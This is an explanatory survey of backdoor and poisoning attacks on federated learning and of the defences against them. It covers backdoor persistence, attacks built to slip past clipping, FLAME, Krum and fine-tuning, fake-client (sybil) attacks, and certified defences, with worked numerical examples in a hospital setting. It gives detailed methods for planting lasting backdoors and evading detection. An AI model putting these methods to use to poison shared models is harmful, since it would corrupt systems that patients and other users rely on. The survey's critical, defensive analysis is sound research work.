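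Backdoors fade at very different rates. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, a backdoor set off by cars in front of striped walls lasted longer than one set off by green cars, perhaps because green cars look more like the images honest clients have. Timing also mattered. Early in training, all clients are learning the same basic patterns, and their large combined updates soon overwrite a backdoor. Later, their updates mostly reflect peculiarities of their own data and cancel out, so a backdoor planted then can last a long time. In the word-prediction model, 94% of the weights represented individual words, and clients changed only the weights for words in their own data, so honest clients rarely overwrote a backdoor that used rare words.

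*STAIN-FL* (2026) finds that a backdoor's success rate declines unevenly. It fell quickly while it was above 40% but could then stay at lower levels for hundreds of rounds. In the most persistent case, with plain averaging, it never settled below 20% in the 919 rounds after the attack. That may still be enough for an attacker who can try the trigger several times.

As with label flipping, fading is mainly a problem for attackers who control a few phones. A malicious hospital that takes part in every round can renew the backdoor until training ends.

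### Avoiding what honest clients will change

A client can make a backdoor last by using inputs that honest clients don't have. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) calls these edge-case backdoors. They make the model fail on inputs that look easy but are unlikely to appear in the training or test data. Honest updates therefore do little to correct the error, and ordinary tests don't reveal it. The harm can fall on a minority. In a hospital consortium, for example, the model might misread X-rays of patients with unusual anatomy.

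The paper also proves that, in general, a model that is robust to backdoors must also be robust to adversarial examples, and achieving that robustness is a major unsolved problem. A second result suggests that no efficient procedure can reliably detect whether a model contains a backdoor. Because both results concern the general case, they count against any promise to stop every possible backdoor, but they don't rule out a defence that works against the backdoors attackers actually use.

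A malicious client can also plant its backdoor in weights that honest clients barely change. In *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022), the client finds the weights that have recently changed least and updates only those. If four weights changed by 0.05, 0.002, 0.04 and 0.001 in the last round, it would alter only the second and fourth. This takes one additional line of code in an existing attack. In tests on ten language and image tasks, it could double the time a backdoor lasted.

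Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, have the attacker simulate what other clients will do next. The attacker chooses its update $\Delta$ to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[L_{\text{backdoor}}\big(w_{t+i}(\Delta)\big) + L_{\text{ordinary}}\big(w_{t+i}(\Delta)\big)\Big]$$

where $w_{t+i}(\Delta)$ is the shared model $i$ rounds later, which depends on the update sent now. The attacker can't see the other clients' data, so it imitates their training with samples of its own. It then calculates how a small change to its update would affect the backdoor after several such rounds, and adjusts the update accordingly. It looked nine steps ahead on CIFAR-10 and two or three on language tasks.

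In one experiment, the server limited the length of updates, and 100 of the 20,000 contributions it received were malicious, all sent at random points in the first 500 rounds. At the end of training, the backdoor still worked 60% of the time, compared with 20% for an attack that didn't look ahead. Wen and colleagues designed the attack for servers that only limit update length, and they report that it doesn't break other defences.

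### Splitting the trigger

The distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2020, divides an artificial trigger among several malicious clients. For example, if the trigger is four small blocks of white pixels, each of four clients trains with one block, and the attacker later shows the model all four together. As *FedSurrogate* (2026) explains, no single update contains the whole pattern, so inspecting one client's update reveals less. But each client's contribution is weaker. According to *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026), attackers often have to poison more data or continue for longer to get stable results.

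Liu, Zhang and colleagues find in *Beyond Traditional Threats* that DBA's backdoors also fade quickly if each malicious client submits only one update. Their version trains on every combination of one, two or three blocks, so that the model also learns how the blocks belong together. The table shows the attack success rate 120 rounds after the attack.

| Dataset | DBA | All combinations |
|---|---|---|
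| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 64.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.7% | 79.5% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 1.0% | 57.8% |

The researchers tried to keep the total number of altered pixels similar, but their attack uses more malicious clients than DBA. Four blocks have $2^4 - 2 = 14$ such combinations, and the attack assigns each one to a different client, while DBA needs only four malicious clients for the same trigger. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having more attackers, not from the combinations.

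The number of combinations also grows quickly. With nine blocks, the attacker needs 510 clients, one for each combination, which is more than most attackers could hope to control. Feng, Lai and colleagues, in *SADBA*, instead spread the combinations evenly over however many clients the attacker has, which reduces the minimum for nine blocks to nine clients. They also choose the trigger's position separately for each image, and they let malicious clients that have learned less of the backdoor train for longer.

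### Pulling the shared model towards one target

Malicious clients that train separately on poisoned data have the same difficulty as honest ones: their data differs, so their updates partly cancel. Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, avoid this in an attack called CollaPois. The attacker pools the data of the clients it controls, trains one backdoored model $X$ before the attack, and gives it to all of them. Whenever the server selects one of these clients, the client submits

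$$\psi\,(X - w_t)$$

where $\psi$ is a random number, for example between 0.9 and 1, that makes the updates less uniform. If the current weight is 2 and the target is 5, a client with $\psi = 0.95$ sends 2.85. It doesn't multiply this by the number of clients, as in model replacement. The shared model moves towards $X$ over many rounds because the malicious updates all agree while the honest ones are scattered.

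The tests of CollaPois used handwritten characters from 3,400 clients and short texts from 5,600. When the attacker controlled 0.5% of the clients, the backdoor success rate was above 70% for 15% of the honest clients, even with training methods meant to resist attacks. These clients were selected from the results as the worst affected, so the average was lower. On the handwriting task, the success rate was 98% for the most affected 1% of clients and 32% for the less affected half. Clients were at greatest risk when their mix of labels resembled the attacker's. In a hospital consortium, hospitals with patients similar to the attacker's would be more exposed, and an average over all ten hospitals could hide this.

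Lai and colleagues also derive a formula for the minimum share of clients the attacker needs. This share falls as honest updates become more scattered. The formula relies on the approximation $\cos\beta \approx 1 - \beta^2/2$, which is poor at large angles. Suppose every honest update points partly against the attack, at an angle of 80 degrees to the line between the current model and $X$, and $\psi$ is about 1. The formula gives a minimum of 2.5% malicious clients, but the same argument with the exact cosine gives about 15%. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the formula for the claim that a very small share can be enough.

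The success rate of CollaPois fell by only 1% over 40 rounds, compared with 40% for model replacement. But CollaPois clients keep sending malicious updates whenever the server selects them, so this result may not show how well the backdoor lasts without further attacks.

### Small updates over many rounds

Neves's attack, MIGO, begins late in training and adds the backdoor gradually instead of replacing the shared model in a single round. The malicious client trains on a dataset in which 60% of the examples are correctly labelled. If its model has moved too far from the shared model after a batch, the client pulls it back, and it applies a second limit before submitting the update. To keep the update about as large as honest ones, it estimates their size from recent changes in the shared model, much as XFED does. If the server examines particular layers, such as the output layer, the client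 copies those from a model it has trained honestly and puts the backdoor in the others.

In the most restricted test, the attacker controlled one client among 1,000, and the server selected ten clients per round. Over 1,000 rounds, the server selected the malicious client about 15 times (ten would be typical). The backdoor became a little stronger with each selection and weakened slightly in between. By the end, the three kinds of backdoor had success rates between 79% and 97% on CIFAR-10.

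How long the backdoors lasted depended on the task. With 1% malicious clients and an attack of 300 rounds, a backdoor that made the model label Southwest planes as trucks reached 99% success and still worked 91% of the time 600 rounds later. One that made it label dogs as trucks fell from 93% to 33%, because honest clients had plenty of dog images. A word-prediction backdoor reached 100% but was gone within 100 rounds, which shows that a rare trigger doesn't guarantee persistence.

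Neves also compared MIGO with earlier attacks. Three of the ten clients in each round were malicious, and the server limited the length of updates. The table gives each attack's highest success rate on CIFAR-10, then its success rate 600 rounds after the attack ended.

| Attack | Dogs as trucks (common) | Southwest planes as trucks (rare) | Dogs as cats (unseen class) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement | 92%, then 0% | 100%, then 31% | 98%, then 78% |
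| Neurotoxin | 98%, then 13% | 100%, then 76% | 99%, then 78% |
| MIGO | 97%, then 47% | 100%, then 94% | 99%, then 86% |

The last column overstates the lasting effect of the attacks. Neves removed all dogs from the honest clients' data, and a model trained without dogs will often label them as cats anyway. In another run, where the server's defence blocked the attack, the model still labelled about 66% of the dogs as cats. The lasting effect of the attacks was therefore closer to 10 or 20 percentage points. The planes are a better test, because the model would normally recognise them.

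Another experiment resembles the hospital consortium more closely. Twenty institutions, four of them malicious, each held about 1,000 images and took part in every round. The honest institutions could correct the model in every round, but the backdoors for rare inputs and for the unseen class still reached more than 90%. The server used plain averaging, so the result doesn't show how a consortium with defences would fare.

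## Defences against backdoors and the attackers who adapt to them

A server that expects backdoors can limit how far each update moves the model, reject updates that look suspicious, or repair the model after training. Many such defences exist, but *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning* (Wan, Qu and colleagues, 2023), a review of over 200 papers, concludes that these defences perform reasonably well only against specific types of attack.

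### Clipping and noise

Model replacement requires a very long update, so the simplest response is to shorten it. In norm clipping, the server sets a maximum length $M$ and replaces each update $\Delta_k$ with

$$\frac{\Delta_k}{\max\left(1,\ \lVert \Delta_k \rVert / M\right)}$$

An update shorter than $M$ stays the same, while a longer one keeps its direction but shrinks to length $M$.

Suppose ten hospitals count equally, and one of them wants to move two of the shared model's weights by 3 and 4, a distance of 5. To overcome the averaging, it submits (30, 40), which has length 50. If $M$ is 2, the server divides this by 25 and uses (1.2, 1.6). After averaging, the attacker moves the shared model by only (0.12, 0.16), or 4% of the distance it wanted. The server leaves an honest update of (0.6, 0.8) unchanged because its length is 1. If the attacker submitted the same update every round and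 honest training didn't counteract it, the attack would cover the whole distance in 25 rounds.

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), Sun, Kairouz and colleagues tested clipping on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s, and it kept its updates within the clipping limit, which it knew. With one malicious client in every round, a limit of 3 stopped the attack and hardly affected ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5 did not stop it, but also adding a little random noise to the weights made the backdoor less successful.

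These conditions suited the defence. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so the server could set a tight limit without affecting many of them. The honest clients also had correctly labelled 7s, which counteracted the backdoor, whereas honest hospitals would have no X-rays with the attacker's mark. Sun and colleagues do not say how to choose the limit or the amount of noise.

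Other tests gave mixed results. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), clipping cut a backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 26% without reducing ordinary accuracy. On Reddit comments, three backdoors still succeeded 60% to 70% of the time after clipping, and adding noise lowered two of these rates by only about 5 percentage points. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that settings strict enough to stop their word-prediction backdoors also greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy.

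Clipping also leaves a backdoor update unchanged if it is shorter than the limit. The attack in *FTA* (2023) adapts its trigger to each image, so the model has to change less to learn it. The paper tests the attack against a server that discards the longest and shortest updates and limits the rest to their average length. This defence weakened earlier attacks considerably on three image datasets but had less effect on FTA.

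### FLAME and DeepSight

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, combine clipping and noise with a check on the direction of each update. In every round, the server does the following:

1. It measures the angle between each pair of updates. A clustering algorithm then looks for a group with similar directions that includes more than half the clients, and the server discards every update outside this group.
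2. It finds the median length of all the updates, including the discarded ones, and shortens any remaining update that is longer.
3. It averages the remaining updates and adds random noise to the resulting model.

If five honest updates have lengths 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and two malicious ones have lengths 1.1 and 30, the median, and so the limit, is 1.1. If the longest update passes the first step, it counts as if its length were 1.1. As long as most clients are honest, the median stays within the range of honest lengths, so attackers can't raise the limit above the longest honest update. The limit also falls automatically as honest updates get shorter later in training.

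Some earlier defences sorted updates into two groups and always discarded the smaller one, even when nobody was attacking. An attacker could also evade these defences by planting several different backdoors at once, so that at least one was grouped with the honest updates. FLAME addresses both problems by keeping one majority group and treating every other update as an outlier. With ten hospitals, however, the majority group may contain only six, so the server could discard updates from up to four honest hospitals with unusual patients.

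Nguyen and colleagues accept that an attacker can make a malicious update look ordinary, and they rely on the noise to remove what the first two steps miss. Their argument comes from differential privacy. If a model would behave almost identically with or without certain training data, then poisoned data can't have changed it much. According to their theorem, the model is "backdoor-free" if the noise added to each weight has standard deviation

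$$\sigma = \frac{S}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{p}}$$

where $S$ is the clipping limit, $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the guarantee (smaller is stronger), and $p$ is the probability that the guarantee fails.

The proof covers only linear models, and the evidence for neural networks is experimental. The amount of noise is also a problem. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $p$ at one in 100,000, $\sigma$ is 4.8 times $S$ for every weight. In a model with a million weights, the noise would be nearly 5,000 times as long as a typical client's update, and the model would be useless. The server has to add far less noise to keep the model working, which makes the theorem's guarantee very weak.

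DeepSight, from an overlapping group of researchers, examines how each submitted model behaves. In the version that *Venomancer* (2024) tested, the server generates 20,000 random inputs for each of three random seeds and looks at the output layer's responses, so it doesn't need any real data. It groups clients whose models seem to come from similar training data and discards groups in which too many models show signs of training on a narrow set of examples. This can expose a client that trained mostly on backdoor images. The client can respond by mixing in more ordinary images, though that usually weakens the backdoor.

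### Comparing updates with trusted data

All these methods compare clients with one another. FLTrust, the best defence against untargeted attacks in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, instead compares them with $\Delta_0$, the server's own update from clean data. After rescaling all updates to the same length, the server weights each one by its score, which is the cosine of the angle between it and $\Delta_0$, or zero if the cosine is negative:

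$$s_k = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta_k \cdot \Delta_0}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}\right)$$

A simplified model with two weights shows why FLTrust works better against untargeted attacks than against backdoors. Suppose the first weight matters for ordinary X-rays and the second only for X-rays with the attacker's mark. The server and nine honest hospitals all compute the update (1, 0). If the tenth hospital sends (−1, 0) to ruin the model, it scores zero and has no influence. If it instead trains honestly on ordinary X-rays and adds a backdoor, it might send (1, 1). The angle between this and the server's update is 45 degrees, so the score is 0.71. The second weight then moves by about 0.05 in this round, compared with 0.1 under plain averaging, but training on the server's data will not move it back.

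### What CRFL certifies

Certified defences try to avoid this cycle of attack and response by proving that certain attacks can't succeed. The best-known one against backdoors in federated learning is CRFL, which Xie, Chen, Chen and Li introduced in 2021. In each training round, the server clips the shared model's weights and adds noise to them. After training, it makes many copies of the model with different random noise, runs each new input through all of them and returns the most common answer.

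The proof relies on the margin of this vote. Suppose 80% of the noisy copies classify an X-ray as "pneumonia" and 20% as "healthy". If a backdoor of limited size can provably change at most 10% of the copies' answers, "pneumonia" still wins by at least 70 to 30. The certificate then guarantees the same answer for this X-ray with or without the attack.

The certificate applies to one input at a time, so a model may have certified answers for some X-rays and not for others. It doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct, since the model might have been wrong without any attack. It also holds only up to a certain size of attack, which depends on such things as the number of malicious clients, the share of their data that they poison and how much the trigger changes an input. The server can calculate how large an attack its model would withstand, but it can't observe how large the actual attack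 was. (Other certificates limit only the number of malicious clients, whatever those clients send.)

### Removing the backdoor after training

The server can fine-tune the finished model on its own clean data instead of keeping malicious updates out. Ye and colleagues did this to restore a language model's refusals. Fine-tuning weakens a backdoor just as continued honest training does, and the server doesn't need to know the trigger.

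Ordinary fine-tuning may leave too much of the backdoor in place. Super-fine-tuning repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate, so that large steps disrupt the backdoor and small ones restore accuracy on ordinary inputs. It worked on centrally trained models. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied it to federated models and found that it destroyed the models' accuracy without removing the backdoor. They fixed this by limiting the size of each gradient during fine-tuning.

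This version removed a backdoor planted by one malicious client among 20, with little loss of accuracy. With eight malicious clients, it failed at every gradient limit tested, even though the server had 2,000 clean images. It did better against Forget-Me-Not, an existing attack designed to survive super-fine-tuning. With eight malicious clients, that backdoor's success rate was 95.5% before fine-tuning and 35.7% afterwards.

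### An attacker who sees everything

Fenaux and colleagues also claim to break 13 existing defences with at most four malicious clients among 20, and in some cases with one. Their attacker knows the defence and its settings, and sees every honest update before sending its own. They ran attacks against seven of the defences and argue from the design of the other six that an attack would work. One of those six combines fine-tuning with pruning, which deletes some of the network's neurons, and they reason that an attack that survives one kind of repair should survive both.

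The attacks all look for the strongest backdoor the server will accept. Against Krum, the attacker mixes its backdoored update $\Delta_m$ with the honest average $\bar\Delta$ and submits

$$\alpha\,\Delta_m + (1-\alpha)\,\bar\Delta$$

with $\alpha$ as large as it can be without Krum rejecting the result. One malicious client was enough. Krum selected its update in every round, with $\alpha$ between 0.4 and 0.6. The model's ordinary accuracy even improved, because the malicious update contained information from all the honest clients, while Krum would otherwise have used only one client's work.

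The attacker responded to norm clipping by scaling its updates to the limit. With eight malicious clients, this worked at every limit the researchers tried. Tighter limits only delayed the backdoor, and they reduced ordinary accuracy by up to 20%.

Two malicious clients broke the FLAME defence. They trained on ordinary and backdoor images together, with one penalty for updates that pointed away from those of the honest clients and another for updates shorter than the maximum length FLAME allowed. The resulting updates pointed in an acceptable direction and were as long as FLAME permitted.

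These figures come from CIFAR-10 images spread evenly among the clients. FLAME was harder to break in other settings. It took four malicious clients when the images were spread unevenly and eight on MNIST, so the maximum of four doesn't hold in all of the researchers' own tests.

### Combining two kinds of defence

Fenaux and colleagues explain these failures with a single quantity, the deviation of an attack. If $f$ of $n$ clients are malicious, the deviation is

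$$\delta = \left\lVert\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{\text{honest}}\Delta_i\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{f}\sum_{\text{malicious}}\Delta_i\right] \right\rVert$$

This is the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious update that one would expect in a given round.

Krum, clipping and FLAME act on updates that are unusually long or far from the others. Larger deviations make malicious updates easier to tell from honest ones, so there should be some value $\delta_1$ above which such a defence always works. Below it, malicious updates look like honest variation. Fine-tuning, by contrast, fails to remove strongly planted backdoors. A backdoor with a small deviation changes the model only slightly, so a little clean training can remove it, and there should be a value $\delta_2$ below which fine-tuning always works.

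An attacker facing both defences needs a deviation between $\delta_2$ and $\delta_1$. If detection catches everything above 5 and fine-tuning removes everything below 3, the attacker can aim for 4. If better fine-tuning removes everything below 6, no deviation works. The title compares detection to an anvil and fine-tuning to a hammer.

This also explains why combining two defences of the same kind may add little. FLAME's clustering and clipping both handle large deviations. Its noise is meant to handle small ones, but Fenaux and colleagues argue that the noise works only when few clients are malicious.

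They tested six combinations, using 2,000 clean images for fine-tuning. The table shows how many of the 20 clients had to be malicious for the attack to succeed on CIFAR-10. The last two columns describe the fine-tuned model under that attack, or with up to eight malicious clients if the combination blocked the attack.

| First defence | Malicious clients needed, first defence alone | Malicious clients needed, with fine-tuning | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
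|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics (compares updates by several distance measures) | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median of group averages | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |
| The same, repeated with ten random groupings | 2 | 2 | 94.3% | 81.2% |

The first three combinations also held when the images were spread unevenly and when the clients trained on MNIST. The other three failed. In terms of the theory, the first defence in each of these lets through deviations too large for fine-tuning to remove. For example, attackers can scale up their updates enough to move their groups' averages far to one side, which shifts the median slightly for every weight. Adding fine-tuning therefore works with only some defences.

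### Weaknesses in the evidence

Fenaux and colleagues count an attack as successful only if its success rate exceeds 50%. Against the three combinations that held by this standard, attacks still succeeded 12% to 38% of the time, depending on the setting. Several older attacks achieved only 3% to 4% against the same combinations, so the model's ordinary error rate doesn't fully explain these figures. If 35.5% of marked X-rays still fool the model, as with Multi-Metrics, and each attempt is independent, an attacker with three marked X-rays has a 73% chance that at least one will work.

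The theory suggests that $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ exist, but it leaves open the main question of whether fine-tuning reaches far enough to close the gap. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that it does, although they also write that their experiments show the conjecture "holds true". The experiments support it for the attacks tested, but they can't rule out a better attack.

A better attack might exploit the deviation measure, which describes only a single round. An attacker could keep its deviation small in every round and build up a strong backdoor over hundreds of rounds, much as Neves's attack does. The final backdoor might then be harder to remove than its deviation suggests. Two backdoors with the same deviation may also differ in how well they survive fine-tuning, for instance because one uses weights that fine-tuning on ordinary images hardly changes.

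The tests of the combinations may also have been too easy. Fenaux and colleagues reused the attacks they had designed for the first defence. They argue that the best attack on that defence must also be the best attack on the combination, since both call for the largest deviation the server will accept. This argument fails if deviation doesn't fully determine how well a backdoor survives. A more demanding test would let the attacker simulate the server's fine-tuning and choose an update that both passes the first defence and survives the fine-tuning. The Forget-Me-Not attack is designed to survive fine-tuning, but they report its result only against fine-tuning alone.

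The server also needs clean data. The 2,000 images were 4% of the training set, slightly less than one client held. For ten hospitals with 1,000 X-rays each, 4% would be 400 X-rays with reliable diagnoses, which a university might be able to obtain. But in the experiments, the server's images came from the same collection as the clients'. If the university's X-rays came from a student clinic, fine-tuning on them might remove some of what the model had learned about children or rare diseases.

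The results also depended on how much data the server had. In the first version of the paper, fine-tuning after Krum with eight malicious clients lowered accuracy from 79.9% to 76.0% when the server had 2,000 images, and from 80.2% to 63.4% when it had 500. Fine-tuning on 500 images removed more of the backdoor, probably because the model overfitted to them and forgot much of what it had learned. Even with 2,000 images, the three successful combinations reached only 75% to 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with about 85% for an undefended model under attack from eight clients.

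The server doesn't know the trigger, so it can't use the attack success rate to decide when to stop fine-tuning. Fenaux and colleagues suggest fine-tuning for 100 passes over the data and keeping the version with the highest ordinary accuracy, which the server can measure. In their tests, that version always had an attack success rate below 50%, but this might not hold for a different backdoor.

All of these experiments used small images and artificial triggers, and Fenaux and colleagues leave text and audio to future work. Results from language models give some reason for caution about text. *ProtegoFed* (2026) tested GraCeFul, a leading defence that finds poisoned examples in a language model's training data. With 10% of the data poisoned, GraCeFul found a much smaller share of the poisoned examples across ten federated clients than in central training, and the backdoor succeeded more often.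 GraCeFul works differently from the *Hammer and Anvil* combinations, so this result doesn't show that they would fail on text. As of October 2026, there appears to be no independent replication of the *Hammer and Anvil* results and no published attack that defeats the three successful combinations.

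## Fake clients, hidden updates and proofs of correct behaviour

Robust rules and backdoor defences rely on honest clients outnumbering malicious ones, and most of them need access to each client's update. An attacker who can register enough clients can outnumber the honest ones. The operator may also encrypt updates to protect honest clients' privacy, which prevents the defences from inspecting them individually.

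### One attacker with many clients

A fake client, or sybil, is one of several identities that a single attacker runs. In a network of ten hospitals, checking each member at admission protects well against fakes, because a hospital is hard to fake. But a company that owned six of the ten would control a majority even though all six were real.

Phones are easier to fake. Cao and Gong (2022) point out in *MPAF* that free emulators can run many simulated Android phones on one computer and give the attacker full control of each. A check for genuine devices, like the one in Google's system, should reject emulators. The attacker then has to buy or break into real phones, which makes each client harder to get but doesn't limit how many the attacker can control.

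An attacker can corrupt a federated model with very few fake clients. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) gave each of ten honest clients all the training images of a different handwritten digit, then added fake clients that held 1s labelled as 7s. With one fake client, the model classified 35.9% of 1s as 7s. With two, it misclassified 96.2% of them this way, while accuracy on the other digits only fell from 90.2% to 88.8%. The two fake clients were a sixth of all the clients, but they outnumbered the one honest client that had correctly labelled 1s.

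Fake clients can also prolong training needlessly, because many systems keep training until the model's error or the size of the updates settles. In the published version of the work, *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (2020), five fake clients alongside ten honest ones kept the model from settling for as long as they liked. They could then let training finish normally, which makes the attack harder to notice. Multi-Krum prevented this only if it was configured to tolerate enough attackers.

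### FoolsGold

FoolsGold, the defence that Fung and colleagues propose, needs no upper limit on the number of attackers. It assumes that fake clients with a common goal send updates that resemble one another more than honest updates do. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It adds up all the updates each client has sent so far, and measures the cosine of the angle between each pair of totals.
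2. It finds each client's highest similarity to any other client. If a client resembles one that has an even closer match elsewhere, the server reduces the first client's similarity score, since it may be an honest client that happens to look like a fake.
3. It subtracts each client's highest remaining similarity from one, and rescales the results so that the most distinctive client scores 1.
4. It pushes the scores towards 0 or 1 and uses them as weights. With the standard setting, a score below about 0.38 becomes 0 and a score above about 0.62 becomes 1.

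Suppose two fake clients have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and an honest hospital has similarities of 0.2 and 0.1 to them. Step 2 reduces the hospital's 0.2 to 0.04, so it scores 0.96 before rescaling and 1 afterwards. The fake clients score 0.05, which step 4 turns into 0. Step 4 matters when there are many fake clients. In one test, 990 fake clients attacked a system with ten honest ones. If each had kept a weight of 0.05, together they would have counted about as much as 50 honest clients. FoolsGold stopped the attack, but a version without step 4 failed.

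This reverses the reasoning behind Krum and Multi-Krum, which treat close agreement between updates as a sign of honesty. When honest clients have very different data and the fake clients all have the same data, Multi-Krum discards honest updates and keeps those from the fake clients.

FoolsGold does worst against a single attacker, which has no accomplice to resemble. Fung and colleagues suggest running Multi-Krum alongside it, set to expect one attacker. In their test, the combination stopped a lone attacker and a group of five fake clients at the same time. However, adding Multi-Krum also brings back its difficulty with unusual hospitals.

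Fake clients can also make their updates look different from each other. If two of them both want to move the model by (1, 0), one can send (1, 3) and the other (1, −3). The cosine between these updates is −0.8, so they seem opposed, but they add up to (2, 0), the same total as two updates of (1, 0). The server can respond by comparing only the weights that matter most to the model's output, where the added differences would disrupt the attack. This defence worked on handwritten digits when the server compared fewer than 10% of the weights. At 1%, honest clients' updates began to look alike too, and accuracy fell.

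In another version of the attack, the fake clients calculate how similar their updates are to one another and send poisoned updates only while that similarity is low. At the strictest threshold that Fung and colleagues report, the attacker needed at least ten fakes for every honest client with opposing data. That would be expensive with stolen phones but cheap with emulators. The researchers accept that a knowledgeable attacker with enough fake clients can defeat FoolsGold.

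FoolsGold is also awkward to use on phones, where fake clients are the bigger danger, because a phone that takes part only once has no history of updates to add up. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients. With 1,000 clients, FoolsGold needs 499,500 comparisons.

### An attack that needs no data

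Fake clients have no genuine training data, and most of the earlier attacks need some. Cao and Gong's attack, MPAF, works without it. The attacker picks a useless model $w'$, for example one with random weights, and in every round each fake client sends

$$\lambda\,(w' - w_t)$$

where $w_t$ is the current shared model and $\lambda$ is a large number, one million in the experiments. All the fakes pull towards the same point in every round, so their efforts add up. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) places this attack at the simplest end of the range, because it requires so little knowledge and ability.

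With 1,000 genuine clients and plain averaging, adding ten fake clients reduced the model to random guessing. The trimmed mean did better, but on a dataset of customer purchases, 100 fakes still lowered accuracy by 32% and 250 lowered it by 49%, even though the server knew exactly how many fakes there were and trimmed that many values from each end.

This attack works even though the rule removes every fake value, because the server also removes an equal number of honest values from the other end. If 100 fakes all send huge positive values for some weight, the server discards them along with the 100 lowest honest values, and averages the remaining 900 honest values. When the honest values follow a normal distribution, this raises the average by about a fifth of a standard deviation, in the attacker's chosen direction, every round. The attack's strength levelled off as Cao and Gong increased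 $\lambda$ because making the fake values larger changes nothing once they are already the most extreme.

Norm clipping didn't protect the trimmed mean from fake clients. On small pictures of clothing, accuracy was 85% without an attack or clipping, and at most 68% under attack, whatever the clipping limit. Drawing only 1% of the clients per round also made little difference, because the fakes remained the same share of the pool. Cao and Gong didn't attack a system with a real registration process, so their results show what fake clients can do once admitted, but not how many an attacker could get admitted.

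### Certificates that count malicious clients

*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) offers a guarantee that holds whatever the malicious clients send. The server trains many separate models, each with a random set of $k$ of the $n$ clients, and decides the output for each new input by a vote among the models. Malicious clients can corrupt only the models they helped to train.

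Let $p_y$ be the share of models that vote for the winning label and $p_z$ the share that vote for the runner-up. With $m$ malicious clients, the worst case is that every model they touched switches from the winner to the runner-up. The winner survives if

$$p_y - p_z > 2 - 2\,\frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where the fraction is the share of client sets with no malicious member.

Ten hospitals form 45 pairs, so with $k=2$ the server trains 45 models. Suppose 36 of them classify an X-ray as "pneumonia" and nine as "healthy". One malicious hospital belongs to nine pairs. If all nine models switch, "pneumonia" still wins by 27 to 18. Two malicious hospitals belong to 17 pairs and could make "healthy" win by 26 to 19, so this result is guaranteed against only one malicious hospital. Even a unanimous vote would be guaranteed against only two, or one if each model were trained on three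 hospitals. Larger sets make each model more accurate but expose more models to each attacker.

In an experiment with 1,000 clients, the server trained 500 models, each on a set of ten clients. It could certify the correct answer for 88% of handwritten digits when 20 clients were malicious, but for none when 61 were. With sets of this size, the formula can't guarantee an answer against more than 66 malicious clients, however many models the server trains. The method also lowers accuracy somewhat when there is no attack, because each model learns from so few clients.

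*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides the clients into groups and trains one model per group, but its guarantee also covers only a limited number of malicious clients. Cao and Gong write that the 2021 guarantee "does not consider fake clients", although the 2021 paper explicitly counts injected fakes as malicious. The disagreement has little practical effect, because in the experiment with 1,000 clients the certificate would not cover an attacker who could get 61 fakes admitted, whether or not fakes count as malicious.

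### Why a server might not be allowed to look

Krum, FLAME, FLTrust and FoolsGold all require the server to read individual updates, and an update can reveal the data used to compute it. For example, a unit in the first layer of a neural network multiplies each pixel $x_j$ by a weight $w_j$, adds up the results and adds a constant $b$. If a hospital takes one training step on one X-ray, the change to $w_j$ is proportional to $e\,x_j$ and the change to $b$ is proportional to $e$, where $e$ is the unit's error signal. The server can divide the first change by the second to get the pixel. If $b$ changed by 0.5 and $w_1$ by 0.1, the first pixel has brightness 0.2, and the server can recover the rest of the image in the same way.

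A real update combines many X-rays over many training steps, which makes reconstructing them much harder but not always impossible. *SMTFL* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) treats reconstruction of training data as a threat from both the server and other clients. The ten hospitals therefore have a strong reason to hide their updates from the university that runs the server. An operator who wants to inspect updates for attacks is asking the hospitals to give up part of that protection.

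### Adding up updates without seeing them

In the usual form of secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server sums the updates, and the server learns only the sum.

Suppose three hospitals each send an update for one weight, measured in hundredths. The honest hospitals, A and B, have updates of 2 and 1, and the malicious hospital, C, has 47. The arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 99 plus 1 gives 0. Each pair of hospitals shares a mask, which is 35 for A and B, 81 for A and C, and 62 for B and C.

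| Hospital | Update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +35, +81 | 18 |
| B | 1 | −35, +62 | 28 |
| C (malicious) | 47 | −81, −62 | 4 |
| Sum | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The abnormal update is the smallest of the three numbers the server receives. The server may find a sum of 50 suspicious if it expected about 5, but it can't tell which hospital is responsible, or whether all three sent about 17. If C had sent 6, even the sum would have looked ordinary.

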